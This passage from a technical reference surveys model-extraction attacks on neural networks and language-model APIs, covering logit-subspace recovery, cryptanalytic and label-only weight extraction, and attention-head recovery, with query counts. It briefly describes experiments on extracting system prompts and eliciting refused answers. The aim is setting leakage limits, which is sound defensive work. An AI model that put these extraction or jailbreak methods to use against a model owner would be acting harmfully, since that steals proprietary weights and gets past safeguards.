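How much each query extracts depends heavily on the method as well as on the API. Solving for five tokens at once extracted only a fifth as much per query as comparing four with a reference token, because the calculation greatly amplified small rounding errors. In theory, it should have extracted more. Among the methods that use only the chosen token, the best extracts about seven times as much per query as the simplest, so an owner who had calibrated a limit on the simplest would have been wrong by that factor.

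If an API returns only the chosen token, no method can extract more than log₂ N bits per query, where N is the number of tokens that could be chosen. The limit is 8.2 bits for 300 tokens, and would be 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 with no restriction on logit bias.

The ceiling also implies a minimum number of queries. Suppose each logit may lie anywhere in a range of width B, and an attacker wants it to within ε. Locating one logit takes log₂(B/ε) bits, so the attacker needs at least

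log₂(B/ε) / log₂ N

queries per logit. With B = 100, N = 300 and 18 bits of precision, this comes to about 3.0, and the best method used 3.7. That leaves little room for improvement, although the formula assumes that the logits are independent and that all values in the range are equally likely. Carlini and colleagues call this unrealistic, and an attacker who knew the usual distribution of logits could probably do better. (The simple division in the table gives only 4.9 bits out of a possible 8.2 because it leaves out the bits needed to locate the logit within its range.)

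### From bits about logits to bits about weights

All these rates measure information about logits. That information counts as leakage about the weights only where the recipient could not have predicted the answer. After enough queries, the recipient can predict most of each answer from the subspace, even without any side knowledge at the start.

In the example model, each of the first 8,192 logit vectors can contain 128,256 new numbers. Together they fix the subspace. After that, 8,192 numbers determine any further logit vector, and the recipient can calculate the other 120,064. The answers to n prompts therefore contain at most

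8,192 × (128,256 + n − 8,192)

independent numbers, for any n above 8,192. At n = 550,000, where the total response size equals the size of the weight file, this gives 5.5 billion numbers. At 16 bits each they amount to 88 billion bits, or about 8% of the file, by a calculation made for this reference. It ignores rounding, which leaves a few unpredictable digits at the end of each logit. Even so, the cap appears to overstate the leakage about thirteenfold.

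Of those 88 billion bits, roughly 16 billion describe the subspace, or equivalently the final matrix up to the unknown S. The remaining 72 billion describe the final residual streams for particular prompts. These vectors depend on the weights in all 80 layers, so they count as leakage about those weights, but nobody has published a way to recover a transformer's weights from them. A limit based on known attacks therefore excludes these 72 billion bits, although a cap on response size counts them in full.

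The number of queries needed to extract the final matrix depends on what each query returns. An attacker who receives complete logit vectors from the example model needs about 8,192 queries. Calculations made for this reference, using the rates in the table, give about 263 million queries for the best method using top-five log-probabilities and about 3.9 billion for the best method using chosen tokens. A limit of a million queries would therefore prevent extraction by the last two methods but not by the first.

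For researchers with full logits, a limit at 1% of the known attack would allow 82 tokens, which is about a paragraph of text. The owner could also decide that the final matrix is not worth protecting. Carlini and colleagues write that knowing it has no immediate practical consequences, and in the example model it is a small part of the file. But no published attack on a transformer would then provide a number for setting the limit on logit queries, so the owner would need another basis for it. A more practical compromise might be to give every researcher logits for the same fixed list of tokens, with fewer tokens than the model's width. The rank of the answers could then never reach the width, and the answers would not reveal the rows of W for tokens off the list.

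### Other structure in the logits

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same subspace and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000 in queries. OpenAI had asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold the widths of its gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson and colleagues also used the subspace to detect when a provider had updated a model, and to identify which model had produced a single complete output. They suggest providers might regard this as a useful form of transparency.

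Within the subspace, the logits lie on an ellipsoid that is particular to the model. This is because the rescaling step just before the final matrix places every residual-stream vector on a sphere, apart from adjustments that one can fold into the matrix, and a linear transformation turns a sphere into an ellipsoid. Carlini and colleagues show that finding the ellipsoid would narrow the unknown S down to rotations and reflections. Finding it requires about h²/2 logit vectors, and their method's computing time grows as h⁶. For the example model, h²/2 is about 34 million and h⁶ is about 3 × 10²³. They demonstrated the method only on Pythia-14M, a very small model.

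*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* proposes using this ellipsoid to verify which model produced an output, which depends on the ellipsoid being hard to find. According to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026), the best known method for finding it through a typical API takes a number of queries that grows with the cube of the width. For a width of 8,192, the cube is about 550 billion. This is expensive but still polynomial, and *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* describes it as far from a cryptographic guarantee. In contrast with Finlayson and colleagues' result, one complete output contains enough information to tell which known model it came from, but copying the identifying property takes far more.

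The subspace concerns one position in a text, but Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) consider whole continuations in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*. They arrange the model's logits in a table with a row for each possible opening of a text and a column for each possible continuation and next token. If the table has rank d, then d numbers summarise everything about an opening that affects what the model writes next. They prove that if the table is close enough to rank d, an algorithm with access to logits can learn to imitate the model with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with d, the vocabulary size and the length of the text.

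This theorem covers the whole model, which no result on the final matrix does, but real models do not yet meet its condition. It requires the error of the rank-d approximation to shrink like 1/d raised to some large power. On OLMo2-1B, an open model, Golowich and colleagues measured a decline of about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a tiny model trained on children's stories, and the resulting copy, with a rank of 4,000, produced readable but clumsy sentences. The algorithm reproduces the model's function without recovering any of its weights.

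Golowich and colleagues also explain why access to logits matters. Some models of rank 2 can encode noisy parity, a problem that computer scientists widely believe nobody can solve efficiently from random samples alone. The samples contain the information, but extracting it would take too much computation. A learner that can choose its own logit queries avoids this difficulty. Two interfaces can therefore reveal similar numbers of bits but differ greatly in how usable those bits are.

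### Extracting whole networks

Some attacks recover every layer, but of much smaller and simpler networks. Nearly all target fully connected networks that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so as the input changes smoothly, the output follows a straight line that bends when a neuron switches on or off. The bend reveals that neuron's weights, except for their scale and sign. After recovering one layer, the attacker can calculate the inputs to the next and repeat the process.

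The current line of work began in 2020, when Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated extraction as a cryptanalysis problem. According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), the 2020 attack recovered a network with 100,000 parameters in less than an hour, using about 3 million queries. If each answer was one 64-bit number, the attack received about 1,900 bits per parameter (calculated for this reference). The time needed to find the neurons' signs grew exponentially with the number of neurons, so the method worked only on networks with very few layers.

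In 2024 Canales-Martínez and others found a faster way to recover signs. They reported success on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, or 1.2 million parameters, but they assumed that the attacker already knew the absolute values of the weights. Foerster and others then showed that the existing method for finding those values failed beyond the third layer. Liu and colleagues fixed that step and carried out the first complete extraction of networks with eight layers, though each layer had only eight neurons. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copies were accurate to within 0.04% on 73% of the input space. Complete extractions therefore advanced more in depth than in size between 2020 and 2025.

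Another group of attacks uses only the label that the network assigns to an input. The first, in 2024, took exponential time. In 2025 Carlini and others presented one that they said needed only polynomial time and polynomially many queries. Ito, Miura and Todo disputed this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). The attack has to observe each neuron switching on or off, and in trained networks some neurons almost never switch. The attack can ignore a neuron that is always off, since it has no effect. But a neuron that is always on passes its input through to the later layers, and leaving it out causes errors that stop the attack. Ito and colleagues found that the number of queries needed to see such a neuron switch grows exponentially with the network's depth.

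They also proposed a remedy, which infers what an always-on neuron contributes from the behaviour of neurons in the next layer. The recovered model matches the original as long as the always-on neurons stay on, and the chance that they do not is exponentially small. The dispute therefore ended with a better attack. Query counts for exact recovery can make a model look safer than it is, because recovering every weight may take an exponential number of queries while an attacker can do without some of the weights.

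*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed query counts for attacks that see only labels. The main target had 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten possible labels, and the attack recovered weights up to each neuron's sign. A choice among ten labels contains at most 3.3 bits. The last two columns were calculated for this reference.

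| Layer | Recovered weights and biases | Queries | Bits in the labels | Label bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,160 | 21 million | 69 million | 16,500 |
| Second | 4,160 | 1.8 billion | 6.0 billion | 1.5 million |
| Third (26 of 64 neurons) | 1,690 | 4.9 billion | 16 billion | 9.6 million |

Chen and colleagues recovered the first layer to within about 2⁻⁴⁴, or about 44 bits per weight. The labels they used contained several hundred times as many bits as that layer's weights, and the excess was far greater for deeper layers. This supports the objection that response size overstates what an attacker can learn, but it also shows how much room there is for better attacks. The labels from about 55,000 queries could hold as many bits as the first layer's weights, according to a calculation made for this reference, and no theorem rules out an attack that needs only a few times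 that many queries. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the limit on the information in a label does not establish how many queries a recovery takes.

Computing time has fallen faster than query counts. Chen and colleagues needed 4.2 hours for the second layer and estimate that the 2025 method would have taken two months, with about the same number of queries. Query counts can also fall. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) presents a way to find signs by reusing answers the attacker has already collected, whereas the earlier method needed many extra queries for this step. The new method correctly identified 506 of 510 signs on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons.

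That made possible the first complete extraction of trained networks from labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and Ito and colleagues had trained them to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Carlini and others had also demonstrated a complete attack from labels, but on an untrained network.

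Biswas and colleagues point out that many different sets of weights produce identical labels, so high agreement on labels does not show that anyone has recovered the weights. High agreement can also be hard to achieve. When they reconstructed two networks trained on a standard set of small photographs, the copies agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time, even though the procedure used gradients and activations that a real attacker would not have.

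### What still protects large transformers

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues listed five reasons why these attacks do not work on commercial language models. The models take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot make tiny changes to the input and watch for a bend in the output. They use activation functions other than ReLU. They contain attention, normalisation and residual connections, which the attacks cannot handle. They are orders of magnitude larger, and their APIs return numbers with limited precision. The attacked networks accepted any real numbers as input, and those that returned raw outputs computed them in 64-bit arithmetic.

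Some of these differences already matter less. Chen and colleagues list attacks on networks with other activation functions. Researchers have also extended label-only extraction to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition and condense groups of neighbouring values into one. Sun and others first attacked networks that take the average of each group. Chen and colleagues then attacked networks that take the largest value, and recovered all the convolutional layers of a version of LeNet-5, a small classic example, from about 2 billion labels. Most attacks had also required the attacker to know the number and size of the layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement for ReLU networks with raw outputs. Its attack guesses the size of each layer and checks for signs that the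 guess is wrong, so hiding a model's dimensions is weak protection.

The example model still has about 700,000 times as many parameters as the network that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted in 2020, and Chen and colleagues found that the number of queries per weight rises steeply with depth. Attention and normalisation may be a more fundamental obstacle, because they leave no straight segments between the bends for an attacker to measure.

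The other two obstacles come from the API, and an owner who grants internal access may remove them. A research server might return logits at full precision. It might also accept arbitrary embedding vectors in place of tokens, since some interpretability experiments require this. A researcher could then change the input by as little as they liked. The query counts from public APIs would no longer apply to such a server, especially if it also returned activations or gradients.

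## The same measure applied to gradients and activations

A label or a probability is one number, but a gradient or a set of activations can contain thousands or millions of numbers, so extracting a model from them takes far fewer queries. The total number of bits needed falls by much less, because each answer is much larger.

### Input gradients

A linear model computes f(x) = w·x, where x is a list of d inputs and w is a list of d secret weights. Its gradient with respect to the input is always w, so a single gradient query reveals the entire model, as *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out. Recovering the model from outputs takes d queries, which is 784 for images of 784 pixels. One gradient query is also enough for logistic regression if the output f is known, because the gradient is f(1 − f)w and dividing it by f(1 − f) gives w.

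Their main theorem concerns a network with one layer of h hidden ReLU units:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0),

where Aᵢ holds the d input weights of unit i. As long as no unit switches on or off, the gradient stays constant at the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the units that are on. When unit i switches, the gradient jumps by wᵢAᵢ or its negative. The algorithm moves along a random line through the space of inputs, finds each jump by repeatedly halving an interval, and subtracts the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. A further 2h queries settle the signs. The total is on the order of h log h queries. The proof assumes that the vectors Aᵢ are linearly independent, so the network cannot have more hidden units than inputs.

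A counting argument shows that this is close to the best possible. The network has dh + h unknowns, and each gradient query returns d gradient entries and one output. If each number determines at most one unknown, any method needs at least h gradient queries. An output query returns only one number, so a method that uses only outputs needs at least dh + h queries, about d times as many. With 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, the minimum is 100 gradient queries or 78,500 output queries.

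Both minimums amount to 78,500 numbers. Milli and colleagues also show that an attacker without gradients can approximate each one by slightly changing each of the d inputs in turn and observing the output, which raises their algorithm's query count by a factor of about d. A gradient can therefore replace roughly d outputs, and it uses about as much of a cap on response size as they do. An owner who limits the number of queries regardless of type would badly misjudge gradients, and can avoid this by counting bits instead.

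Milli and colleagues also tried a cruder method on larger networks, training a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. On MNIST (handwritten digits), a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 output queries. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), the same type of network took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 output queries. The advantage shrank to about tenfold for two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, at 75% accuracy. Gradients helped most when the attacker had no suitable images. With random noise as input, a copy of the digit classifier reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 71% after 10,000 output queries.

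These savings also look different if we count the numbers the attacker received. Assuming each gradient was for a single output and each ordinary answer contained ten class probabilities, we calculate that the attacker on MNIST received about 7,800 numbers from gradients, compared with 10,000 from ordinary answers. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, the gradients contained three times as many numbers as the outputs they replaced for the small network, and about thirty times as many for the two larger ones. The experiments measured accuracy on test images, so they are evidence about functional copies, not about how many weights anyone could recover.

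Later work found savings of a similar size. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions. It reports on MEGEX, which trains a copy of the model without any real images. With gradients, MEGEX reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries, while a comparable attack without gradients used 20 million. Oksuz and colleagues object to calling such attacks "black-box" merely because the weights are hidden, since a learner can get nearly as much information from a server that returns gradients as from the weights.

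None of these targets was a language model. If recovery takes one gradient number per weight, an attacker would need input gradients at about 8.6 million token positions to recover the example model. Finding jumps in the gradient would not work, because the example model's activation function is smooth, so its gradient changes continuously. An attacker could still train a copy to match the gradients, but the results on VGG11 and ResNet-18 suggest that the advantage shrinks as models get more complex.

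### Processed gradients and rankings

Processing the gradient before returning it may not reduce the leakage much. Milli and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many slightly altered versions of an input to show more clearly which pixels matter. The averaged gradients were practically as useful to the attacker as the raw ones. They have just as many entries, and gradients at nearby inputs tend to be similar.

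Coarser explanations can help an attacker much less. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied LIME and SHAP, two common methods that score how much each input feature contributed to a decision. They attacked five families of simple classifiers on six tabular datasets. Using the scores to choose which features to vary gave no systematic advantage over choosing at random.

LIME also returns the edges of the interval in which each feature value lies, and these edges improved the copies' agreement with the target by up to 41 percentage points. By default, LIME takes the edges from the quartiles of a background dataset, so they reveal essentially no bits about the model's weights. Attackers who computed quartiles from their own data did about as well. Information that helps an attack therefore doesn't necessarily come from the model. Magara and colleagues caution that their results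 may not extend to neural networks or other explanation methods.

### What a weight gradient contains

A complete weight gradient is as large as the weight file, but most of its entries are redundant if the prompt is short. To see why, take one linear layer that computes y = Wx at each token position. Let δ be the backward signal at that position, meaning the rates at which the loss changes with each entry of y. A small change in the weight Wᵢⱼ changes yᵢ by xⱼ times as much, so it changes the loss by δᵢxⱼ times as much. The same weight acts at every position, and the effects add up:

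∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = Σₜ δₜ,ᵢ xₜ,ⱼ,

where t runs over the token positions. The full gradient is a sum of products of the layer's inputs and backward signals, one product per position.

With only one position, every row of the gradient is a multiple of the layer's input. If x = (1, 2, 3) and δ = (2, −1), the rows are (2, 4, 6) and (−1, −2, −3). Anyone who sees this gradient knows the input up to a scale factor, and if the layer has a bias term, its gradient is δ, which fixes the scale. With several positions, the gradient is a sum of such products, but as long as there are fewer positions than the layer has outputs, the rows generally still span the same subspace as the inputs. An owner who refuses requests for activations but grants requests for weight gradients therefore still reveals much of the information in the activations.

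The same formula shows how far response size can overstate leakage. For a one-token prompt, the inputs and backward signals of all the example model's layers total about 12 million numbers, by a calculation made for this reference. They determine all 70.55 billion entries of the gradient, although rounding adds some unpredictable digits. At 16 bits each, the 12 million numbers take up about 200 million bits, less than 1/5,000 of the response size. The server could send the inputs and signals instead of their products, which would give the researcher the same information and use far less of a cap.

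Most research on gradient leakage studies what gradients reveal about training data rather than weights. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model and exchange weight gradients, which can expose their private data. Oksuz and colleagues name two attacks that exploit this, DLG and iDLG, but leave them out of their review because the gradients are used for training rather than explanation. Activations can also expose private inputs. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs a prompt from a model's internal vectors, but it requires the model's weights. A researcher who sends internal-access queries already knows the prompt and lacks the weights, so these results do not measure how much the queries reveal about the weights.

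### Seeing both sides of a layer

Activations reveal weights most directly when the researcher sees both a layer's inputs and its outputs. Suppose a layer has three inputs and its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, with secret weights 2, −1 and 3. The researcher observes the layer at three token positions.

| Inputs | Output | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 5 | w₁ + w₃ = 5 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2 | w₂ + w₃ = 2 |
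| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | w₁ + w₂ = 1 |

Adding the three equations and halving the result gives w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 4. Subtracting each equation from this gives w₂ = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₃ = 3. The researcher can now predict the output at any further position, so later observations of this layer reveal nothing new about its weights.

The inputs have to be independent. If the third had been (1, 1, 2), the sum of the first two, its output would have been 7, which the researcher could have worked out beforehand. Infinitely many sets of weights would still have fitted the observations, including (3, 0, 2).

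A layer with more outputs needs no more positions, because each output has its own weights but all the outputs share the same inputs. Three positions are enough for a layer with three inputs and a thousand outputs. In general, a matrix with n inputs and m outputs takes n independent positions, which give the recipient nm output numbers for nm weights.

### The example model with every activation exposed

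In the example model, the matrix with the most inputs is the last one in each feed-forward block, which turns 28,672 neuron activations into 8,192 numbers for the residual stream. If the server exposed every intermediate number, a recipient would need 28,672 independent token positions to determine this matrix. The other matrices inside the layers have 8,192 inputs and need only that many positions. Because every layer's inputs would be visible, the recipient could use the same set of about 28,700 positions, or about 40 pages of text, to determine the matrices in all 80 layers.

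The embedding matrix is an exception, because each of its rows appears only when the prompt contains the corresponding token. To see the whole matrix, a researcher would have to use all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. As *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains, logits alone reveal the unembedding matrix only up to a change of basis, but a recipient who also sees the vectors that enter it can solve for the matrix itself.

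According to a calculation made for this reference, the outputs of all these matrices at 28,672 positions total about 3.1 trillion bits at 16 bits per number, or 2.7 times the size of the weight file. A careful recipient could skip the redundant numbers and would then need about one number per weight, which is as much data as the file contains. A cap on response size therefore gives a fairly accurate estimate of leakage for this kind of access, but it overstated the leakage from a file's worth of logits about thirteenfold.

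In the example model, each neuron activation is the product of two numbers, each computed from a different matrix, and one of the numbers first passes through an activation function. An owner could make the weights considerably harder to recover by returning only the product, and many interpretability experiments probably don't need the two factors. A recipient who can also see what the block adds to the residual stream could still solve linear equations for the block's last matrix, but not for the two earlier matrices, which together hold twice as many weights as the last one.

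### How many inputs identify a network

In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) give general theorems about how many inputs, which they call probes, are needed to distinguish one network from another by its responses. They needed these theorems because they wanted to predict properties of a network, such as its accuracy, from its responses to a fixed set of probes.

When only the final output is visible, almost any choice of 2q + 1 probes is enough to distinguish any two networks that have the same design, with q parameters each, but compute different functions. The number is about twice q because the proof compares two networks, which have 2q parameters between them, and each generic probe removes at least one degree of freedom. The theorem applies to analytic functions, which are so smooth that their behaviour near one point determines them everywhere.

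If all hidden activations are visible, recovering the weights takes only one more probe than the network's largest width. The extra probe is for the bias terms. This result covers fully connected networks whose activation function, such as tanh, is analytic, is not a polynomial and never gives the same output for two different inputs. The recipient can undo the activation function and solve each layer as a set of linear equations, which yields the weights themselves and not just the function the network computes. Sarangi and colleagues give examples in which one fewer probe would fail. The theorem excludes a negligible set of weights.

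For a network with 10 layers that are each 1,000 units wide, q is about 10 million. By a calculation made for this reference, the theorems require about 20 million probes with outputs only, or 1,001 with hidden activations. But each of those 1,001 probes returns 10,000 activations, for a total of 10.01 million numbers, exactly one per parameter. If each of the 20 million output-only probes returned a single number, using hidden activations would only halve the amount of data.

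These results do not hold for ReLU networks. For any finite set of probes, one can build two small ReLU networks that output zero at every probe but have narrow peaks at different points between probes, so nobody could tell them apart from their responses. Sarangi and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result, in which the copy has to be accurate only on average. The number of probes then grows with q log q if activations are visible and with the depth times q log q if they are not. A thief would usually be content with a copy that is accurate on average, so the impossibility of exact identification gives the owner little protection.

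For stacks of attention layers, d(2h + 1) + 1 short token sequences are enough when hidden activations are visible, where d is the width and h is the largest number of heads in a layer. The formula doesn't apply to the example model because Sarangi and colleagues left out feed-forward blocks and normalisation to keep the mathematics manageable. Their reconstruction test also left out the residual connections. If the formula did apply, the model's width of 8,192 and 64 heads would give about 1.06 million sequences, compared with 24 billion under the general 2q + 1 bound for its 12.08 billion attention weights (both calculated for this reference).

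In that test they tried to rebuild a two-layer attention network with only 128 weights, a width of four and two heads per layer. They fitted a copy to the responses by ordinary training, either one layer at a time using activations or all at once using only the final outputs. Reconstruction was essentially exact with as few as nine probes when activations were visible, well below the 21 the theorem requires, and took about 31 with outputs only. By this report's calculation, the nine probes returned about 150 numbers and the 31 probes about 340, so seeing activations again reduced the number of queries by a larger factor than the amount of data.

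Some of the remaining advantage may be computational. Fitting one layer with known inputs and outputs is much easier than fitting a whole network from its final output, where training can get stuck even if the data determine the answer. In another test, on a ReLU network with an unusually jagged output, training on the outputs failed to reconstruct the target, but training on the activations reconstructed it almost exactly.

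### The residual stream alone

Researchers often ask only for the residual stream after each layer. They then see what enters and leaves each layer, but not the attention patterns or neuron activations, so they cannot write linear equations for the individual weight matrices.

Each layer of the example model holds about 856 million weights in its matrices and returns 8,192 numbers per position. At one number per weight, the recipient would need about 104,000 positions, by a calculation made for this reference. This is less than four times the earlier figure of 28,700, but it only counts unknowns. It doesn't measure how hard the equations are to solve, and they are nonlinear, with many different settings of the weights producing the same layer. However, the recipient can work on each of the 80 layers separately, a large advantage over someone who sees only logits.

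Sarangi and colleagues cite two 2026 papers on whether anyone can solve a single layer. Both assume the attacker can feed arbitrary vectors into the layer. A research server might allow this, because some interpretability experiments overwrite part of the residual stream to see how the output changes.

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) begins with a single attention head that outputs one number. The unknowns are a d × d matrix W, which determines how much attention each token receives, and a vector v, which determines what each token contributes. If the input is a single token x, it gets all the attention and the output is x·v, so d queries reveal v. With two tokens, the split of attention between them is a sigmoid of an expression linear in W. Since the attacker already knows v, they can compute the split from the output and invert the sigmoid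 to get a linear equation in W. Another d² queries reveal W, so the attack takes d² + d queries in total, one for each unknown number.

In real heads, W is simpler than a full-rank d × d matrix. Each head in the example model works in 128 dimensions, so W has a rank of at most 128. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed then grows with the rank times the width. For a width of 8,192, that product is about 1 million, compared with 67 million for d². The actual number of queries is some constant multiple of that 1 million.

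Several heads are harder to recover than one because the attacker sees only the sum of their outputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that these outputs don't always determine the weights, because when two heads have identical attention patterns, only the sum of their v vectors affects the output. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, get around this by treating such heads as one, since the merged model behaves identically. To separate the rest, they repeat one token m times alongside a slightly different token and observe how the output changes with m. Each head contributes a term of the form cr/(m + r), with its own values of c and r. For H heads, 2H values of m are enough to separate the terms, and further queries establish which terms from different experiments belong to the same head.

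This takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or about four per unknown. In their largest test, Kim and Kim recovered all 132,096 parameters of models with 8 heads and a width of 128, using 524,273 queries per model. For 64 heads and the example model's width, the formula gives about 17 billion queries for one layer, though a version of the method that exploits low rank would need far fewer.

Both papers extend their methods to a layer with a ReLU feed-forward block. The extended methods query an input and its negative and subtract the answers, which cancels the ReLU and leaves only the attention. This requires a ReLU block with no bias terms, but the example model's feed-forward blocks use a different activation function. Neither paper covers the normalisation steps of a full transformer or more than one layer.

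### What 16-bit rounding hides

The theorems on exact recovery assume exact numbers, but a server that returns bfloat16 values rounds each one to about two or three significant digits. Suppose the third input in the three-input example had been (1, 1, 2.01). The true output would be 7.03, but a server that keeps one decimal place would return 7.0, and the recipient would conclude that w₃ is 0 instead of 3. The rounding error of 0.03 becomes an error of 3 in the weight because the third input is so close to the sum of the other two.

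Kim and Kim's method is extremely sensitive to rounding in the answers. Its successful recoveries used answers with 180 decimal digits. When Kim and Kim rounded the answers to ordinary 64-bit numbers, about 16 digits, the method succeeded on 99 out of 100 two-head models of width three. With four heads it succeeded on one, and with eight heads on none. Extra queries raised the four-head figure to 31. In tests with artificial errors on models of similar size, the error in the recovered weights was typically between 7 million and 10¹⁵ times the error in the answers. They did not test 16-bit answers, which are far coarser.

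This is strong evidence about one algorithm but weak evidence about attacks in general. Separating a sum of similar fractions is known to be very sensitive to small errors, and a recipient who can see each head's output separately doesn't need to do it. More robust methods may exist even for hidden heads. For a single head, Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that small errors in the answers cause only limited errors in the weights, under mild conditions on the weights. But the permitted error shrinks as the width grows, and they ran no experiment at a realistic width.

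Linear recovery from fully exposed layers could tolerate rounding much better, because extra positions average out the errors. Suppose the inputs to the example model's widest matrix varied equally and independently in all 28,672 directions, and the server returned exactly the inputs it used but rounded the outputs to bfloat16. By a calculation made for this reference, using exactly 28,672 positions would leave typical errors of at least a quarter of a typical weight. Using twice as many would reduce them to about 0.2%, which is comparable to the rounding error in the stored weights. In this idealised case, 16-bit rounding would double the number of queries the attacker needs but otherwise give the weights almost no protection.

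Real activations vary much less along some directions, such as the eleven that Carlini and colleagues could not detect in GPT-2 Small, than along others. If the inputs vary a thousandth as much along one direction as along the rest, the errors in that direction are a thousand times larger, and averaging them away takes a million times as many positions. However, weights that act only along such directions have little effect on ordinary prompts, so rounding may prevent a thief from recovering the exact weights but not from making a usable copy.

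How much it prevents in a large transformer is unknown. No one appears to have published a test of weight recovery from activations or gradients in a frontier-scale language model, at 16 bits or any other precision. Kim and Kim's largest target is about 1/534,000 the size of the example model and has a single attention layer. The figure of 28,700 positions therefore comes from counting equations, not from a demonstrated attack. An owner who sets limits by known attacks has no number to use for activations. A limit set by the smallest theoretical count could be far too strict, or too generous if the attacker can start from a related open model.

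A team with enough hardware could run the missing experiment on the example model, because its weights are public. The team would record the model's activations at 16 bits, solve for the weights layer by layer, and compare the result with the published weights.

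## The case for estimating leakage statistically

An owner who lets researchers see activations can't base a limit on a published attack, because there isn't one, and a cap on response size would count many bits that reveal nothing about the weights. Estimating the leakage itself could solve both problems. For a deterministic server, the estimate requires a statistical model of what the recipient could have predicted, so that repeated answers count as zero bits and predictable ones count as few.

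For full logits from the example model, estimating leakage statistically might allow much more research. Suppose the budget is 113 billion bits, a tenth of the weight file. A cap on response size would stop the researcher after about 55,000 tokens. If the owner counts only the numbers that the researcher cannot work out from the subspace of earlier logit vectors, the same budget covers about 741,000 tokens, by a calculation made for this reference that ignores rounding. A budget of 1% of the file would run out after 5,500 tokens, before the researcher has the 8,192 vectors needed to predict the rest, so any saving would have to come from side knowledge.

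### Bits leaked about prompts and refusals

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) estimates this kind of leakage for language models, although the secrets it studies are not weights. It defines the leaked bits per query as I(Z;T), where Z is everything a user sees in one answer and T is the property an attacker wants to learn. In three sets of experiments, the attacker tried to extract a system prompt (the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model), to get harmful answers that the model would normally refuse to give, and to recover articles that an unlearning procedure had removed from the model's memory.

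The experiments covered seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. An attacker who saw only the answer text needed about a thousand queries. The number fell to about a hundred when the attacker also saw logits, and to a few dozen when the attacker saw the model's written reasoning.

To estimate the leakage, Kaneko and Baldwin trained a neural network to tell real pairs of answers and outcomes from mismatched pairs. The more the answers reveal about the outcomes, the easier this task becomes, and the network's score is converted into an estimate of mutual information. They used three versions of the method (MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE) and took the highest result.

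The estimates closely tracked the number of queries an attack needed when the attacker adapted each query to earlier answers. On a logarithmic plot of queries against leakage, the slope for each model was between −0.97 and −1.03, so halving the leakage roughly doubled the number of queries. Attackers who only rephrased a fixed set of requests needed far more queries, and the relationship did not hold for them, with slopes between −0.32 and 0.26. An estimate of leakage can therefore predict how much work a skilled attacker has to do, but it is less useful for predicting the work of an unskilled one.

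For weights, the main limitation of these experiments is that the secret was far smaller than the example model's weight file, which has 1.13 trillion bits. The outcome in each pair was a yes-or-no label recording whether the attack had succeeded. Such a label has at most one bit of entropy, so the estimated leakage could never properly exceed one bit, even if an answer contained an entire system prompt.

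### A coin flip that breaks the theorem

Kaneko and Baldwin also state a theorem that would convert leakage into a minimum number of queries. If ε is the error rate the attacker will accept and I is the largest leakage from any one query, they give the minimum as

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I.

Suppose the secret is the result of a fair coin flip and the server reports it. One query leaks one bit and leaves no chance of error. But the formula gives a minimum of ten queries for an error rate of 1/1,024, so the theorem is false as stated.

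The proof correctly begins with Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains. For a fair coin and an error rate of 1/1,024, the inequality implies that the attacker must receive at least 0.989 bits (calculated for this reference), which one query supplies. The proof then mistakenly replaces the 0.989 with log₂ 1,024, or ten bits, even though the secret is only one bit.

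The logarithm makes sense when each answer gives only a faint, noisy hint and the attacker must collect many hints to be confident. That may be why the experiments agreed with the formula. For a very large secret, the formula has the opposite fault and its estimate is far too low. At the same error rate, it implies that an attacker might need only ten bits to learn all of a model's weights.

### Fano's bound for a large secret

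The paper also contains a version of Fano's inequality for secrets with many possible values, and the coin flip does not contradict it. If a secret has B bits and all 2ᴮ values are equally likely, then

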